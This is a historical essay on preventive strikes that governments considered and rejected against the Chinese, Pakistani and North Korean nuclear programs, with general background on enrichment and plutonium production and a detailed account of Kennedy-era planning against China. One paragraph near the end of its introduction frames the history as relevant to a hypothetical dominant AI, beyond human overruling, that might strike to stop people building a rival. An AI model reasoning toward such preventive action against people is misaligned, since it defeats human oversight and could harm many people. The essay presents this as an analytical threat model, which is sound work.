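# Preventive strikes considered and rejected against the Chinese, North Korean and Pakistani nuclear programs

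## What a preventive strike on a nuclear program tries to do

Between 1963 and 1994, governments planned or discussed military attacks on the nuclear programs of China, Pakistan and North Korea. They carried out none of them, and all three countries built nuclear arsenals that they still have. The United States studied ways to stop the Chinese bomb in 1963 and 1964, and in 1994 it considered bombing North Korea's nuclear complex at Yongbyon. In the years between, India, reportedly with Israel, considered destroying Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta. In each case, the country considering an attack had stronger armed forces than the target, which had not yet tested a nuclear weapon.

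Governments sometimes carry out such attacks. In the survey *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which someone targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Most of these attacks came during wars, like the Allied raids on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's bomb project. But Israel's two best-known raids, which destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 and a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007, came without warning. Israel and the United States have since bombed Iran's nuclear sites, in 2025 and again in 2026.

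### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a danger expected in later years, when no enemy attack is under way or imminent. A preemptive strike is meant to forestall an enemy attack that the attacker believes is imminent. According to *Striking First*, a 2006 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, a preemptive attacker wants to strike first rather than second, while a preventive attacker wants to fight sooner rather than later. The standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Israel expected an assault by its neighbors. The study regards that war as arguably the only clear case in a century. Preventive wars are more common, though still rare.

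All the strikes that governments considered against China, Pakistan and North Korea were preventive. China, for example, had no nuclear bomb in the summer of 1964, so it could not have been about to use one. The documents can mislead because officials and scholars often use "preemptive" for both preventive and preemptive strikes. The Bush administration did so in its National Security Strategy of 2002. Schneider (1995), in *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes*, lists the Osiraq raid among "preemptive" strikes. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, a collection of declassified American papers, use the same word for the attacks that Washington considered against China.

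The legal difference between preemptive and preventive strikes is large. A state may use force in self-defense or with the authorization of the United Nations Security Council, and the Council is very unlikely to authorize a first strike. The remaining justification is "anticipatory self-defense", which traditionally requires the attacker to know, with certainty or close to it, that an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive strike fails that test by definition. Some lawyers have proposed loosening the test, for instance to allow an attack when a state is about to lose its last chance to forestall the threat, as Israel could have argued about Osiraq. When *Striking First* appeared, none of these proposals had won wide acceptance.

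The legal position affects the political consequences. Allies are less willing to lend bases or open their airspace for an attack that looks like aggression, and other governments may punish the attacker afterwards. Fuhrmann gives the example of the reactor at al Kibar, which Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked George W. Bush to bomb in 2007. Bush thought the mission militarily simple but declined because he expected "severe blowback" from bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification. Israel then bombed the reactor itself, and few leaders condemned it. Leaders who weigh a strike therefore take the risk of political backlash seriously, but they can overestimate it.

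Preventive and preemptive strikes also require different intelligence. Before a preemptive strike, intelligence officers look for troops massing or aircraft on alert, while before a preventive one they have to predict what another government will be able to do, and will want to do, some years ahead. *Striking First* treats the uncertainty in these predictions as harder to resolve, since the target's own leaders may not have decided yet. A preventive attacker accepts certain conflict now to avoid possible conflict later, so the strike is harder to justify when the later conflict is less likely.

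### The uranium route

A nuclear bomb gets its explosive power from a chain reaction in fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Neither occurs in nature in usable form. *Global Fissile Material Report 2022*, a survey of the world's stocks by the independent experts of the International Panel on Fissile Materials, calls the difficulty of making them the main technical barrier to getting nuclear weapons. Planners therefore target the plants that produce fissile material. Designing and assembling the bomb also takes skill, but much of that work can be done in buildings that nobody would recognize from the air.

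Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, typically to 90 percent or more for a weapon. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to exploit a difference in weight of about one percent. Mines and mills supply uranium concentrate, and a chemical plant converts it into uranium hexafluoride gas. The enrichment plant repeatedly splits the gas into one stream richer in uranium-235 and one poorer in it. A workshop then turns the enriched product into metal and shapes it. Bombers can hit any of these stages, but the enrichment plant takes longest to replace.

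How exposed that plant is depends on the technology. In gaseous diffusion, the older method, compressors push the gas through porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. The gain at each barrier is tiny, so the gas must pass through thousands of them. The American plant at Oak Ridge, built during the Second World War, covered forty-four acres under a single roof and employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak. According to Kemp, by 1945 it was using nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Nobody can hide or move a building that size, but its purpose may be hard to identify. In April 1962 the CIA had photographs of the installation at Lanzhou, in northwestern China, but did not yet know that it was a diffusion plant.

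A gas centrifuge does the same job in a much smaller space. It is a tube that spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules crowd toward the wall, and operators pipe many of these machines together in a "cascade". Wood, Glaser and Kemp, in *Physics Today* (2008), explain why a centrifuge plant is hard to find. It draws about 160 watts per square meter, much like a building where people prepare food, compared with 10,000 for gaseous diffusion, so infrared cameras cannot pick it out. Most of its pipes run below atmospheric pressure and leak almost nothing, so there is no trace to detect beyond a few kilometers. The building can look like any other factory. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, estimates that a plant able to supply one bomb a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

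Centrifuges are also easy to copy. The Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and used them to build the plant at Kahuta. He later sold old parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. An air raid on Kahuta would have destroyed the machines but left the drawings, the suppliers and most of the trained staff. Kemp argues that nearly any state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help. If he is right, the strike considered in the early 1980s was probably about as favorable as a strike on centrifuges can be, because the plant's location was known and it depended on smuggled technology.

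### The plutonium route

A reactor produces plutonium when uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs a neutron and becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium-239 and then into plutonium-239. Operators then remove the used fuel, which is so radioactive that they can handle it only by remote control. The plutonium is chemically separated from the used fuel in a step called reprocessing. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004), a plant dissolves the fuel rods in nitric acid and extracts the plutonium from the solution, all behind heavy shielding.

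An attacker therefore has two possible bottlenecks to strike, the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and both are big. An American satellite photographed the foundations of North Korea's Yongbyon reactor in 1980, about six years before it started up. The reprocessing building, which analysts noticed at the end of the 1980s, was about two football fields long and six stories high, according to *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), the opening chapter of a history of the 1994 crisis. Some analysts still suggested that it was a synthetic fiber factory. Leaked gases can also reveal both kinds of installation. Kemp told MIT News that radioactive xenon and krypton tend to escape, though a careful operator might trap them.

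The effect of a strike depends on which bottleneck it destroys. Destroying the reactor stops the production of new plutonium, but the fuel already removed from it still contains some. Destroying the reprocessing plant prevents the country from extracting the plutonium in that fuel until it builds another plant. A reactor that has been running holds a large quantity of radioactive waste, which an explosion could spread over the surrounding area, so an attacker has good reason to strike before a reactor starts up. The Syrian reactor had not yet begun operating when Israel hit it.

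A country can also follow both routes at once, as China did, and closing one may then not be enough. The National Strategic Research Institute's *China's Historical Plutonium Production* (2021) traces China's work on both routes to the years after January 1955, when Beijing committed to building a bomb.

### Why a strike usually buys time

A truck can carry enough uranium or plutonium for a nuclear bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, estimates that a first, simple implosion bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium, including production losses. Separated plutonium does not need shielding, although it is very dangerous to inhale.

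In Iran, for example, the bombing of June 2025 badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but the enriched uranium probably survived, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Tehran had warned that it might move the uranium if Israel attacked. During the Israeli attack, Bloomberg's *UN Says It Has Lost Track of Iran's Near-Bomb-Grade Uranium* (2025) reported that the IAEA could no longer verify the whereabouts of 409 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for ten warheads. By March 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, thought that almost half of Iran's 60-percent-enriched uranium had been in tunnels at Isfahan and was probably still there. Crellin (2026), in *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan*, noted that the tunnels were the only target that seemed to have escaped serious damage. A month later Grossi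 told the AP, in *Iran's highly enriched uranium likely is at the Isfahan site* (2026), that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was likely at the complex.

Whether destroying a plant delays a country's first bomb depends on how much bomb material the country already has. Let *M* be the material needed for one bomb, *S* the stock in hand, *r* the plant's yearly output and *R* the years needed to replace the plant. Without an attack, the country has enough material for its first bomb after (*M* − *S*)/*r* years. If an attack destroys the plant but misses the stock, the wait becomes *R* + (*M* − *S*)/*r* years, a delay of *R* years. If *S* is already as large as *M*, the attack delays only later bombs.

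That gain in time is the delay, meaning how long an attack postpones a country's first or next weapon. The delay is limited by reconstitution, the rebuilding of a program after an attack, often in hidden or buried sites. *R* is short if the country has a second plant ready or half ready. The big Allied air raid on the Norwegian heavy-water plant in November 1943 set production back by only a few months. After 1981, Iraq protected its program so thoroughly that the 1991 bombing campaign missed some of its facilities. *Striking First* concludes that removing a nuclear threat for good generally requires replacing the government that wanted the weapons, which means invasion. Anything less delays the program by years at best, and the attacker has to hope that something else changes in the meantime.

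### The three targets

China enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion at Lanzhou. The plant made its first weapon-grade uranium in January 1964, so China already had some by the time American officials decided against a strike that September. Washington was also watching a supposed plutonium reactor at Baotou, which its analysts wrongly expected to supply the material for the first Chinese bomb.

Kahuta enriched uranium with centrifuges. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts its initial capacity at about 3,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The panel's figures for China imply that a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes roughly 190 units, so Kahuta could make some 15 kilograms a year, enough for about one bomb. Yongbyon's reactor could produce up to 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained. Lanzhou was far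 larger. The panel estimates that it used about 1.2 million units for weapons work between 1964 and 1980, which at the same rate averages nearly 400 kilograms a year, enough for roughly twenty bombs. But a small plant was enough to make a country a nuclear power, and for a time each of these programs relied heavily on one site.

| Country | Site and route | Would-be attacker | Years | Decision | First test |
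|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Lanzhou (uranium, gaseous diffusion); Baotou (suspected plutonium reactor) | United States, which hoped for Soviet cooperation | 1963–64 | Against an unprovoked strike by the United States alone, September 1964 | October 16, 1964 |
| Pakistan | Kahuta (uranium, centrifuges) | India, reportedly with Israel; rumors also named the United States | 1979 to the mid-1980s | No attack; India reportedly approved a plan and called it off | May 28, 1998 |
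| North Korea | Yongbyon (plutonium, reactor and reprocessing plant) | United States | 1994 | A negotiated freeze, the Agreed Framework | October 2006 |

Fuhrmann explains American restraint toward China and North Korea partly by the expected military costs, and India's restraint toward Pakistan partly by fear of condemnation abroad. His statistical work with Sarah Kreps complicates that account. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states attacked because they believed the other side might use the bomb or behave aggressively once it had one. Contrary to what many scholars had argued, the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not deter them. But the reasons in a few cases can differ from the overall pattern, and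 these three left enough documents and testimony to check what stops a stronger power from striking a target it can find and reach.

The answer matters because a dominant AI might want to stop people from building a rival. A dominant AI is a hypothetical AI system, or group of systems, that human institutions can no longer overrule by force. It would face a similar choice between striking early and living with the risk, and some of what held these governments back might not affect it at all.

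## China, 1963: Kennedy looks for a partner and a plan

President John F. Kennedy had concluded that a Chinese bomb was intolerable before anyone in his government had fully studied what China might do with one. On January 10, 1963, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told CIA director John McCone that the president's greatest concerns were Cuba and the Chinese effort to build a bomb. Kennedy thought a nuclear China would upset world politics so badly that the United States should be ready to take "some form of action" unless Beijing gave up the effort. McCone admitted that the CIA knew very little about the program for certain. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified papers to reconstruct this conversation and much of what followed. Any planning McCone then began was still secret when the paper was published.

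Twelve days later Kennedy spoke for about forty minutes to the National Security Council and a large group of officials. According to *Notes on Remarks of President Kennedy, January 22*, a State Department record, he spent most of that time on Cuba, Europe, foreign aid and the economy, and came to China at the end, while discussing disarmament. American, British and Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and Kennedy hoped that a treaty would put pressure on China not to build a bomb. The Chinese, he said, "loom as our major antagonists of the late 60's and beyond". In another record of the talk, which Burr and Richelson quote, he called halting or delaying the Chinese bomb the "primary purpose" of the negotiations. General Maxwell Taylor noted in *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Gen. Taylor, January 22* that the ban would lapse if China started testing.

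American officials worried less about a Chinese nuclear attack than about how a Chinese test would affect the rest of Asia. In 1961 State Department planners predicted that China's neighbors would see it as more powerful, seek accommodation with Beijing and loosen their ties with Washington. CIA analysts expected other countries to want their own bombs. George McGhee, a State Department official, proposed encouraging India to test first, so that the first Asian country with the bomb would be noncommunist, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk vetoed the idea. Kennedy also shared his specialists' view that Soviet leaders understood the danger of nuclear war better than the Chinese did.

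A good part of the bureaucracy did not share Kennedy's judgment that a nuclear-armed China would be "intolerable". *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) compares the experts' forecasts. Analysts at RAND predicted in December 1962 that Chinese policy would stay "cautious and rational", and in May 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau expected Beijing to avoid rash military action because it was weak. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research institute working for the Pentagon, saw a greater risk that China would escalate a conflict to nuclear war. In the official intelligence estimate of July 1963, analysts doubted that a bomb would make China willing to run much greater military risks, but expected its policy to become more assertive in tone. The acting head of the State Department's intelligence bureau added a footnote saying that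 these two conclusions seemed to contradict each other.

### The Joint Chiefs' list

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how the United States could persuade or force China to sign a test ban. They replied on April 29 with a long study of the options. The mildest were propaganda, diplomatic pressure and a few inducements, such as trade, food aid and membership in international organizations. Stronger options were sabotage or invasion by the Chinese Nationalists on Taiwan, a naval blockade, and a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border. The most extreme were conventional air attacks on the nuclear plants and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a "selected" Chinese target.

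General Curtis LeMay, who signed the cover memo as acting chairman, called it "unrealistic to use overt military force". The Chiefs did not doubt that American aircraft could destroy the plants they had identified, but they saw no guarantee that China would keep a treaty that bombing had forced it to sign. They also expected retaliation and escalation if the United States acted alone, and thought Washington would find the attack hard to justify abroad.

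LeMay's verdict covered only attacks meant to get a signature on a treaty, which was what Nitze had asked about. An attack meant only to delay the bomb would not need a signature. But both kinds of attack risked a wider war, and the Chiefs thought that risk depended largely on Moscow. They wrote that Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence", but they doubted that Moscow would cooperate. Kennedy's civilian advisers took up the idea of Soviet help and paid less attention to the Chiefs' doubt.

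### The approach to Moscow

Kennedy had some reason to hope the Soviet Union would cooperate. It had begun withdrawing its help from the Chinese program in 1959, and the two communist parties were quarreling more and more openly. He had raised the Chinese bomb with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev had shown no interest.

On January 23, 1963, the day after the National Security Council talk, the diplomat W. Averell Harriman wrote to Kennedy outlining a bargain with the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders feared a nuclear-armed West Germany, while Americans feared a nuclear-armed China. A test ban and an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons could restrain both West Germany and China. Harriman thought the United States and the Soviet Union could then compel China to stop its nuclear program, "threatening to take out the facilities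 if necessary".

An American plan for NATO, the multilateral force (MLF), stood in the way. The MLF was to be a fleet armed with nuclear missiles under NATO control, in which West Germany and other allies without nuclear weapons would take part. Washington meant it to give the Germans a say in nuclear matters without giving them a bomb, but to Soviet officials it looked like a step toward one. On May 17, Bundy had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and proposed a private exchange of views about China's nuclear program. Dobrynin turned the conversation to the MLF and complained that the project did not make it easier for his government to deal with Chinese nuclear ambitions. Bundy replied that the force would tie West Germany more closely to NATO and so keep German nationalism in check, which was in Moscow's interest too, but Dobrynin would not discuss China.

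In June, Kennedy announced that Khrushchev would receive an American envoy to negotiate the test ban, and chose Harriman for the job. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, wrote a paper for the delegation's briefing book titled "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability". ("CHICOM" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist.) Barber proposed a series of joint steps that began with political persuasion, led by Moscow, and ended with American and Soviet aircraft together bombing a "minimum complex" of Chinese installations. He thought the Soviets would never agree to such measures unless Washington dropped the MLF or changed it substantially.

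Kennedy considered making that concession. At a cabinet meeting before Harriman left, William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, mentioned the possibility of working with Moscow against the Chinese program. Kennedy asked about giving up the MLF as part of a nonproliferation agreement. Bundy thought the force could be a bargaining point, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved to abandon it now. Kennedy let the matter drop, so Harriman went to Moscow without the concession that Barber considered essential.

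At a White House meeting on June 21, Kennedy asked how to handle China in the Moscow talks. Foster answered that if the United States and the Soviet Union could get together, they could deal with the Chinese "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities", according to the diary of Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Foster presumably meant a bombing that the attackers would pass off as a mistake. The government cut the phrase when it first published the diary entry, and the Department of Energy released it only after a later request. Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified documents, published the two versions side by side. Burr finds it hard to see how anyone could have staged such an accident, since the Chinese plants lay deep in the interior. The diary entry shows that officials talked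 about bombing in front of the president, but the released text does not show what he thought of the idea.

At the end of June, Kennedy discussed China with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, who suggested sending Beijing a joint note with the Russians. Harriman stopped in London on July 12 on his way to Moscow. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, he reported that Macmillan agreed China was so sensitive a subject that Harriman should raise it with Khrushchev alone.

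After Harriman reached Moscow on July 14, Kennedy instructed him to stress that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was also to find out what Khrushchev thought about slowing or stopping the Chinese program, and whether the Soviet Union would act against it or "accept U.S. action". Besides seeking a partner, Kennedy was asking whether Khrushchev would stand aside if the United States acted.

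The two sides met in the Kremlin on the afternoon of July 15. Harriman's detailed record, *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, covers more than three hours of conversation, much of it about inspections, trade and Soviet plans for fertilizer. Despite the advice from London, he brought up China with both delegations in the room. When he first asked about it, Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa. Near the end Harriman tried again, saying that before he went home he wanted to talk about what would happen when China exploded its bomb.

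Khrushchev replied that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of forces. He said the French and the British had learned that exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and that so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to afford an arsenal. Harriman pointed out that the Soviet press itself seemed worried by Chinese views on nuclear war. Khrushchev admitted the difference of opinion but said that his "Chinese friends" would come to see that the Soviet position was more realistic. He later joked that Harriman was trying to get him expelled from the party, since people could say that a capitalist supported his views.

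The joke touched on a real difficulty. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for talks meant to repair relations between the two communist parties. On the day Khrushchev received Harriman, the CIA's *The President's Intelligence Checklist* (1963) informed Kennedy that the talks had gone so badly that the parties could not even agree on how to end them, and that the Soviets had just published a "vindictive" 35,000-word reply to the Chinese. Kennedy expected Soviet help because of this quarrel. But Khrushchev was competing with Mao Zedong for the leadership of world communism, and if word got out that he was discussing an attack on a fellow communist country with the Americans, it would strengthen Mao's case against him. Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev would have found such talks politically impossible, however much he disliked the Chinese.

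In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman wrote on July 18 that he had pressed the subject of China "whenever possible", so far without success. He now wanted to say less about the spread of nuclear weapons in general, because the Soviets would probably respond by bringing up the MLF. But he was forming a theory that Khrushchev wanted to use the test ban to isolate China. If nearly every country signed and China refused, China would stand alone on an issue that mattered a great deal to the poorer countries whose support Moscow and Beijing were both seeking. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*, had told Harriman that "all 130 countries" should join, and that pressure from Africa in particular would then be very great. On this theory, Khrushchev was quite willing to embarrass China, provided he could do it through a treaty that looked like a contribution to peace.

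France complicated even the treaty, because it was an American ally with nuclear weapons and was not going to sign. Khrushchev could hardly help isolate China, his own difficult ally, while France stayed out. On July 23, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy*, Washington planned for Harriman to tell the Soviets that if they made a reservation about France, the United States would make a similar one about China.

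In a later conversation, which Harriman reported on July 27, Khrushchev again denied that a Chinese bomb would threaten the Soviet Union. He predicted that it would make Beijing "more restrained", because countries without nuclear weapons always shouted loudest. Soviet officials took the same line for the rest of the summer. A September State Department intelligence paper, published by the National Security Archive, quotes a Soviet statement of August 21 that two or three bombs would only make China less secure, since the "imperialists" would aim more of their own at it. It is impossible to tell how much of this Khrushchev believed, because he would have had reason to say it even if he didn't. He refused to discuss joint action, but he does not seem to have threatened to defend China if the United States acted alone.

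The three governments signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5. It banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but it did not bind China, which had refused to join. Kennedy kept sounding out the Soviets that fall. On October 10 he asked Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, when China would have the bomb. Gromyko said he did not know and that the Soviet Union had given the Chinese nothing. But he accepted that an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons would make China's political position "more difficult and delicate".

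### An attack plan without Moscow

The Pentagon began planning an attack within days of Khrushchev's refusal. On July 31 William Bundy, a senior Defense Department official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, secretly ordered the Joint Chiefs to prepare a contingency plan for a conventional attack on China's nuclear plants that would cause the "severest impact and delay". He set aside treaties, the main subject of the April study, and asked how far bombing could set the program back.

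At 4:30 that afternoon, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kennedy convened the National Security Council to discuss "Chinese Communist Intentions". Whether the meeting was related to the order is unclear. Burr and Richelson presume that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara approved the order, and think that Kennedy may have asked senior defense officials to look into military action. At a press conference the next day, Kennedy called the prospect of a nuclear China "menacing". He said that China would take some years to become a full nuclear power, and that he wanted to take "some steps now" to make that less likely.

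The planners had faulty intelligence about their targets. The Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* judged that the plant at Lanzhou could not make weapon-grade uranium before 1966, and more likely not until 1968 or 1969. Analysts at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that the building had room for about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages a bomb program would need. In fact, Lanzhou was less than six months from making weapon-grade uranium. Taiwan's intelligence service believed the plant was already active, but nobody in Washington seems to have taken the report seriously.

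The Americans worried more about the supposed reactor at Baotou. The plant there actually made uranium tetrafluoride, a compound used in making enriched uranium. China was building its plutonium reactor at Jiuquan. That reactor was years from completion, and American analysts did not find it until 1964. An attack in late 1963 could have destroyed the Lanzhou plant if the planners had included it, but the intelligence gave them little reason to treat it as urgent.

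The plan took months. In early November Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, found an "Operational Air Plan" for China unsatisfactory. The Chiefs finished a plan in mid-December, more than three weeks after Kennedy's assassination. They considered a conventional attack feasible, but it would require many sorties (flights by individual aircraft). Burr and Richelson suspect that this number led the Chiefs to recommend studying a nuclear attack on the same plants. They assume that civilian officials ignored the proposal.

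The number of sorties required also made a secret air strike unrealistic. Foster told a historian in August 1964 that Kennedy liked to wonder aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities, since there were only a couple of them. Although the origin of a single unmarked plane might have been uncertain, wrecking industrial plants deep inside China would have taken a series of heavy raids, and there would have been no doubt who sent them.

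### Taiwan offers commandos

The Nationalist government on Taiwan was a more willing partner than Moscow. It had lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949 and still hoped to return, and a Chinese bomb would have made a return much less likely. Its pilots already flew American U-2 spy planes over Chinese nuclear sites. In September 1963 McCone invited Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of President Chiang Kai-shek and the head of Taiwan's security services, to Washington. To hide the CIA's role, the administration announced that the invitation had come from the State Department.

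Washington had spent years restraining the Nationalists. In August 1962, Harriman had instructed the American ambassador in Taipei, in *Message From the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, to refuse their request for landing ships and bombers for the time being and to limit support for small air drops to two transport planes. A raid on a nuclear plant would be much more ambitious than an operation those two planes could support.

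At CIA headquarters on September 10, Chiang discussed airborne raids on the nuclear plants. He also met McGeorge Bundy that day and asked for American transport and technical help with a commando operation. Bundy was cool toward plans to seize territory on the mainland because he did not want to start a major war or reunite Beijing and Moscow. But he told Chiang that the United States was "very interested" in whether they could plan something to delay China's nuclear growth, and that any such measure would need the most careful study.

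Kennedy met Chiang the next day and asked whether 300 to 500 men could really be flown to a place as distant as Baotou without the Chinese shooting the planes down. Chiang replied that CIA officials had told him the day before that the operation was feasible. This is unlikely to have reassured Kennedy, who had let the CIA land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, where Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. He told Chiang that he did not want another operation based "more on hope than on realistic appraisals", and that both governments first needed better intelligence about conditions on the mainland.

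But he did not reject the raid. A few days later McCone and Chiang agreed to set up a joint group to study attacks on the nuclear sites by Nationalist teams. Any operation would need approval at the top of both governments. The group's activities are still unknown, but other work on covert action continued. Sometime that fall a Nationalist pilot tried and failed to fly a U-2 with an infrared camera over Baotou to learn whether the supposed reactor was running. The Americans would treat the site as off limits to attack if it was. On November 18 Taylor circulated a paper to the other Chiefs on ways to prevent or delay the Chinese bomb, under the heading "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO".

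Not all the planners were enthusiastic. When the Chiefs proposed an interagency group to look for ways to impede the Chinese program, William Bundy wrote on December 13 that he was not sure anything was "really feasible". He suggested giving the matter to the committee that supervised CIA covert operations, and the deputy secretary of defense, Roswell Gilpatric, asked McCone to take it up.

### How serious Kennedy was

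The historian Gordon Chang first documented these discussions publicly in 1988, and argued that Kennedy had seriously pursued the use of force. In his own history of nuclear decisions, published the same year, McGeorge Bundy dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, is closer to Bundy, arguing that Kennedy had no specific action in mind when he instructed Harriman and was not really pressing for a strike. Burr and Richelson side with Chang. Wang (2020), in a University of Chicago thesis, emphasizes diplomacy and interprets the test ban as Kennedy's attempt to use the Sino-Soviet quarrel to stifle the Chinese program.

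Bundy was wrong about the planning. The Pentagon ordered an attack plan and the Joint Chiefs wrote one, while the CIA agreed to study commando raids with a foreign government. Bundy also had an interest in playing the matter down, because he had passed Kennedy's wishes to the CIA, approached Dobrynin himself and encouraged Chiang to keep thinking about the nuclear plants. But military staffs routinely prepare plans that their leaders never intend to use, so the attack plan is weak evidence of what Kennedy wanted.

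The best evidence of Kennedy's intent is the July instruction to Harriman. Freedman is right that "action" could mean many things, including diplomatic pressure. But Harriman had written to Kennedy about taking out the facilities, the delegation's briefing book included a proposal for joint air strikes, and Foster had raised an "accidental drop" in Kennedy's presence less than four weeks earlier. Kennedy and Harriman must both have understood that force was one of the possibilities. Foster's story about the anonymous airplane supports the same conclusion, but it is weaker evidence because he told it a year later and had proposed something similar himself.

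Yet Kennedy repeatedly held back when a decision had a downside. He dropped the idea of trading away the MLF as soon as Rusk objected, and he asked the kind of questions about Chiang's proposal that he had failed to ask before the Bay of Pigs. No released document shows him approving a target or a date, or saying that he would attack without Soviet consent. He wanted the Chinese program stopped and was willing to explore using force, with Moscow's help if he could get it. Burr and Richelson take his interest in a strike more seriously than Freedman does, but they concede that nobody will ever know whether he would have ordered one once he knew the consequences.

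Kennedy never saw a proper analysis of those drawbacks. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, finished one in April 1964, five months after the assassination. By then the decision was Lyndon Johnson's, and he had kept McGeorge Bundy as national security adviser. Bundy still hoped for Soviet cooperation and approached Dobrynin again in September.

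## China, 1964: the case against attack and the decision to let the test happen

Kennedy had assumed that a Chinese bomb would seriously harm the United States. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, spent much of 1963 examining whether that was true. He had a draft of more than 200 pages by June and circulated a version half as long in October. According to Burr and Richelson, officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies broadly agreed with the paper, but Kennedy probably never saw it. It became the basis for Johnson's April 1964 study of an attack on the Chinese plants.

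### Why a Chinese bomb would change little

Johnson (1963), in *A Chinese Communist Nuclear Detonation and Nuclear Capability*, argued that Chinese nuclear weapons would not alter "the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia. American forces could already destroy China as a functioning state, while China would be unable to reach the United States for many years. At first China would have about fifteen piston-engined bombers of the B-29 type and two jet bombers that might not work. These could damage American bases in Asia, but any Chinese leader who sent them would have to expect nuclear retaliation. Johnson therefore thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland came under serious attack.

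He even thought that a small nuclear force might make China more careful. Its bombers and missiles would be easy to destroy on the ground. If China started a major war, its leaders would have to assume that the United States would be more tempted to strike the mainland to eliminate the nuclear weapons there.

Some officials worried that the United States would lose control over escalation once China had the bomb. Until then, Washington could threaten to use nuclear weapons in an Asian war without fearing Chinese nuclear retaliation. Johnson thought this advantage was already weak. Using nuclear weapons in Asia would have done so much political damage that the threat was not very believable, and it might have led to a confrontation with the Soviet Union. The threat was also of little use against guerrillas. He cited a RAND study of a much larger Chinese force, with a hundred weapons, that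 attacked first. Even then, according to the study, somewhat reinforced American nuclear forces in the Pacific could destroy enough of China's remaining forces to end the serious threat to the American position there.

Like the State Department planners of 1961, Johnson was more worried about the political effects in Asia. He expected Beijing to press for the removal of American bases and to test American commitments with small military moves. He proposed reassuring allies and keeping enough conventional forces in the region to respond to such moves. He also wanted Washington to react calmly to the first test to avoid exaggerating its importance.

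In an October 1963 paper that Burr later published, Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist in the State Department's intelligence bureau, suggested that a modest Chinese nuclear force might serve American interests if it could threaten the Soviet Union but not the United States. He thought such a force would help China resist Soviet pressure and keep the two communist powers apart.

Rusk liked Johnson's study. Robert Komer, who worked for McGeorge Bundy on the National Security Council staff, concluded in November that if China was going to remain cautious, there was "less incentive" to attack it. Even so, Walt Rostow, the head of the Policy Planning Council, promised Rusk a detailed study of an attack and assigned it to Johnson.

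### Four ways to attack

Rostow sent the result to Bundy on April 22, 1964, describing it as the "broad consensus" of a group that included the Joint Chiefs and the CIA. *The Bases for Direct Action Against Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (Johnson, 1964) first ruled out any open attack that was "simply a power play", even one carried out jointly with the Soviet Union, because it would do too much political damage. An open attack needed a justification that other countries might accept. The paper then considered who could carry out an attack and what they could destroy.

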